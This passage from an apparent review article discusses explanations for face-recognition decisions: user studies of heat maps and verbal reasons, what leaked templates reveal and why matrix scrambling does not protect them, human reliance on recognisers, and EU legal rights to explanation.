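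CLIP might help name the groups. Serna used five generative vision-language models to label ten attributes, but none of the labels covered black-and-white photographs. Serna did not try an alignment map, which could translate a group's direction into CLIP's space and rank any list of phrases, including descriptions of the picture itself.

Heat maps may not be a good alternative to explanations in words. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained a fair recogniser on balanced synthetic faces and two biased ones on less balanced collections. In one collection, light-skinned faces appeared only from the front, and in the other, dark-skinned faces did. Forty people compared heat maps from the fair recogniser and a biased one. They favoured the fair recogniser 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when the bias concerned dark-skinned faces, but chose the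 biased one 58.1% of the time when it concerned light-skinned faces.

### What a stolen template reveals

A privacy assessor only needs to know what information someone could extract from a template, not whether the match score depends on it, because a leaked template exposes that information either way. Correlations that would make an explanation unreliable, such as the one between age and glasses, can also help an attacker guess a person's attributes.

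The finding that face templates can be read is important, even though it explains no decision. Rubab and colleagues searched templates with phrases, drew likenesses from them and matched them to celebrities' names. The map they used to match names needed only 3,500 photographs of 350 people, although an attacker would have to run such photographs through the same recogniser. The drawn faces did not pass as the same person, but a generator made for faces might do better. Rubab and colleagues mention earlier work that used a linear map to feed templates into Arc2Face, a face generator trained on 42 million faces.

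Scrambling the templates with a secret matrix may not stop the attack. Suppose that a company multiplies each centred template *a* by an invertible matrix *M*. If *W* was the best alignment map before, the best map for the scrambled templates is *M*<sup>−1</sup>*W*, because

$$(aM)(M^{-1}W)=aW$$

The translation is the same as before. The attacker only needs to get enough scrambled templates for photographs they already have, and doesn't need to know *M*. The company would have to prevent the attacker from getting those templates, or remove the information.

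Öztürk and colleagues' gender filter takes the second approach. But any template that still works for recognition can be linked to other photographs of the same person, which usually reveal gender. The filter therefore protects people best when the attacker has no such photographs. Filtering out gender is also little evidence that information about age, glasses or names has been removed. An assessor should fit new probes and alignment maps to the filtered templates before concluding that the information is gone.

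### Helping someone review a match

An operator reviewing a possible match needs to know what raised the pair's score and whether it is good evidence that the faces belong to one person. People find this judgement hard, and the average person makes mistakes on 10% to 30% of trials in standard tests with unfamiliar faces, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. In earlier work by the same researchers, people assisted by a simulated recogniser did worse than the recogniser alone, because they often overturned its correct decisions and missed its errors.

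A reviewer who overturns even a small share of correct decisions can add more errors than they remove. Suppose a recogniser is right on 990 of 1,000 pairs. A reviewer who catches all ten errors but overturns 2% of the correct decisions makes about 20 new errors, twice as many as the recogniser made. A useful explanation has to help people find errors without making them doubt correct decisions.

Giving people more information about a recogniser's output does not reliably achieve this. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) compared people who saw a recogniser's match score with people who saw only its yes-or-no decision. The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the decision leaned towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. The recogniser was right every time, and no participant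 equalled it. *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024) found that showing dissimilarity scores beside wrong labels did not affect people's decisions. Both professionals and novices did worse when the advice was wrong.

Working conditions also affect how people use a recogniser's output. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a simulated recogniser helped people most when they had the least time. But they tended to follow its labels even when the labels were wrong, although the instructions truthfully stated how accurate it was.

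None of these experiments gave people verbal reasons for a particular match. The closest evidence comes from *Found in Translation* (2025), in which Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues extended their earlier method of hiding parts of the face and surveyed 61 people. Most respondents (78%) preferred maps of named facial parts to an ordinary heat map, including about 90% of those with a technical background and 71% of the others. Respondents also chose between summaries of the results written by three language models, and they most often picked a well-structured one that referred to the colours on the map.

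Some respondents said they liked the named parts because this was closer to how they compare faces. Phillips and Przybocki cite research showing that people do not know which features they rely on to recognise someone, so this similarity is a poor test of an explanation's accuracy. One respondent preferred the heat map because they did not want an AI's methods translated into friendlier terms if the translation was less accurate. The survey did not test whether either kind of explanation helped people to compare faces.

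Evidence from another matching task is discouraging, though it concerns visual explanations rather than verbal ones. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify hotels from photographs of rooms. Heat maps changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence, but the analysis included only 19 people who used the heat maps and 26 who did not, so it could have missed a modest effect.

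Even an accurate list of shared features can be weak evidence of identity, because many people share them. *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison* (Sony, Jain and Ross, 2026) therefore measures the strength of written explanations with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the photographs show one person with how probable it is if they show two. For example, if "both have a scar on the chin" is true of 2% of same-person pairs and 0.01% of different-person pairs, the ratio is 200, and the scar is strong evidence that the photographs show one person. If "both have brown eyes" is true of 60% and 40%, the ratio is only 1.5. However, the ratio only measures how strongly a feature supports identity, and the recogniser may have ignored that feature.

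An experiment could test whether explanations help operators because they are accurate about the recogniser or because they describe the faces well. One group of operators would see only the recogniser's decision, a second would also see reasons confirmed by editing the photographs, and a third would see equally fluent reasons written without access to the recogniser. If the second group caught more of the recogniser's errors than the third, without overturning more correct decisions, accuracy about the recogniser would have practical value. If the two groups did equally well, a good description of the faces might be enough for this job.

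### What the law asks for

A person wrongly matched or refused by a system may have a legal right to know why. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. For such decisions, Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

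*XAIface* describes a long dispute over whether this includes an explanation of an individual decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, argued that it does, and that people should receive the relevant factors and their weights in a form that helps them challenge the result. The court's judgment did not explicitly discuss the question.

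The Court returned to it in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. Like the NIST principles, this ruling requires an explanation to be understandable and accurate about the system. An explanation from a vision-language model that saw only the two photographs would probably not be accurate about the system. Both cases concerned credit scores, so it is less clear what a court would expect from a face recogniser.

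The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems and phases them in over several years. As adopted in 2024, it classes biometric systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk, but not those that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a phone's face unlock. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions the danger of relying too much on the output. For remote identification, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

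Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation. They can ask the organisation that made the decision what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Neither this article nor the GDPR provisions require a circuit-level account of the network. An organisation could describe the match score, the threshold, the quality of the photographs and what the human reviewers did. If it also names a feature such as glasses as a reason for the match, it needs evidence that the feature affected the score.

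Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues suggest that heat maps may meet the Advocate General's standard, because they show the relevant factors and their weights in colour. But a heat map only marks a place on the face, which gives a person little to challenge. A person could more easily contest a statement that the score was 0.31 against a threshold of 0.30, and that it fell to 0.27 when an examiner edited the glasses out of one photograph.

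Sometimes the best ground for challenging a match is that the system should not have compared the photographs. Phillips and Przybocki give the example of a recogniser designed for frontal faces, which should alert its operators instead of comparing two profile views. A record that one photograph was a profile view could help the person identified contest the match, even if nobody can say which facial features produced the score.
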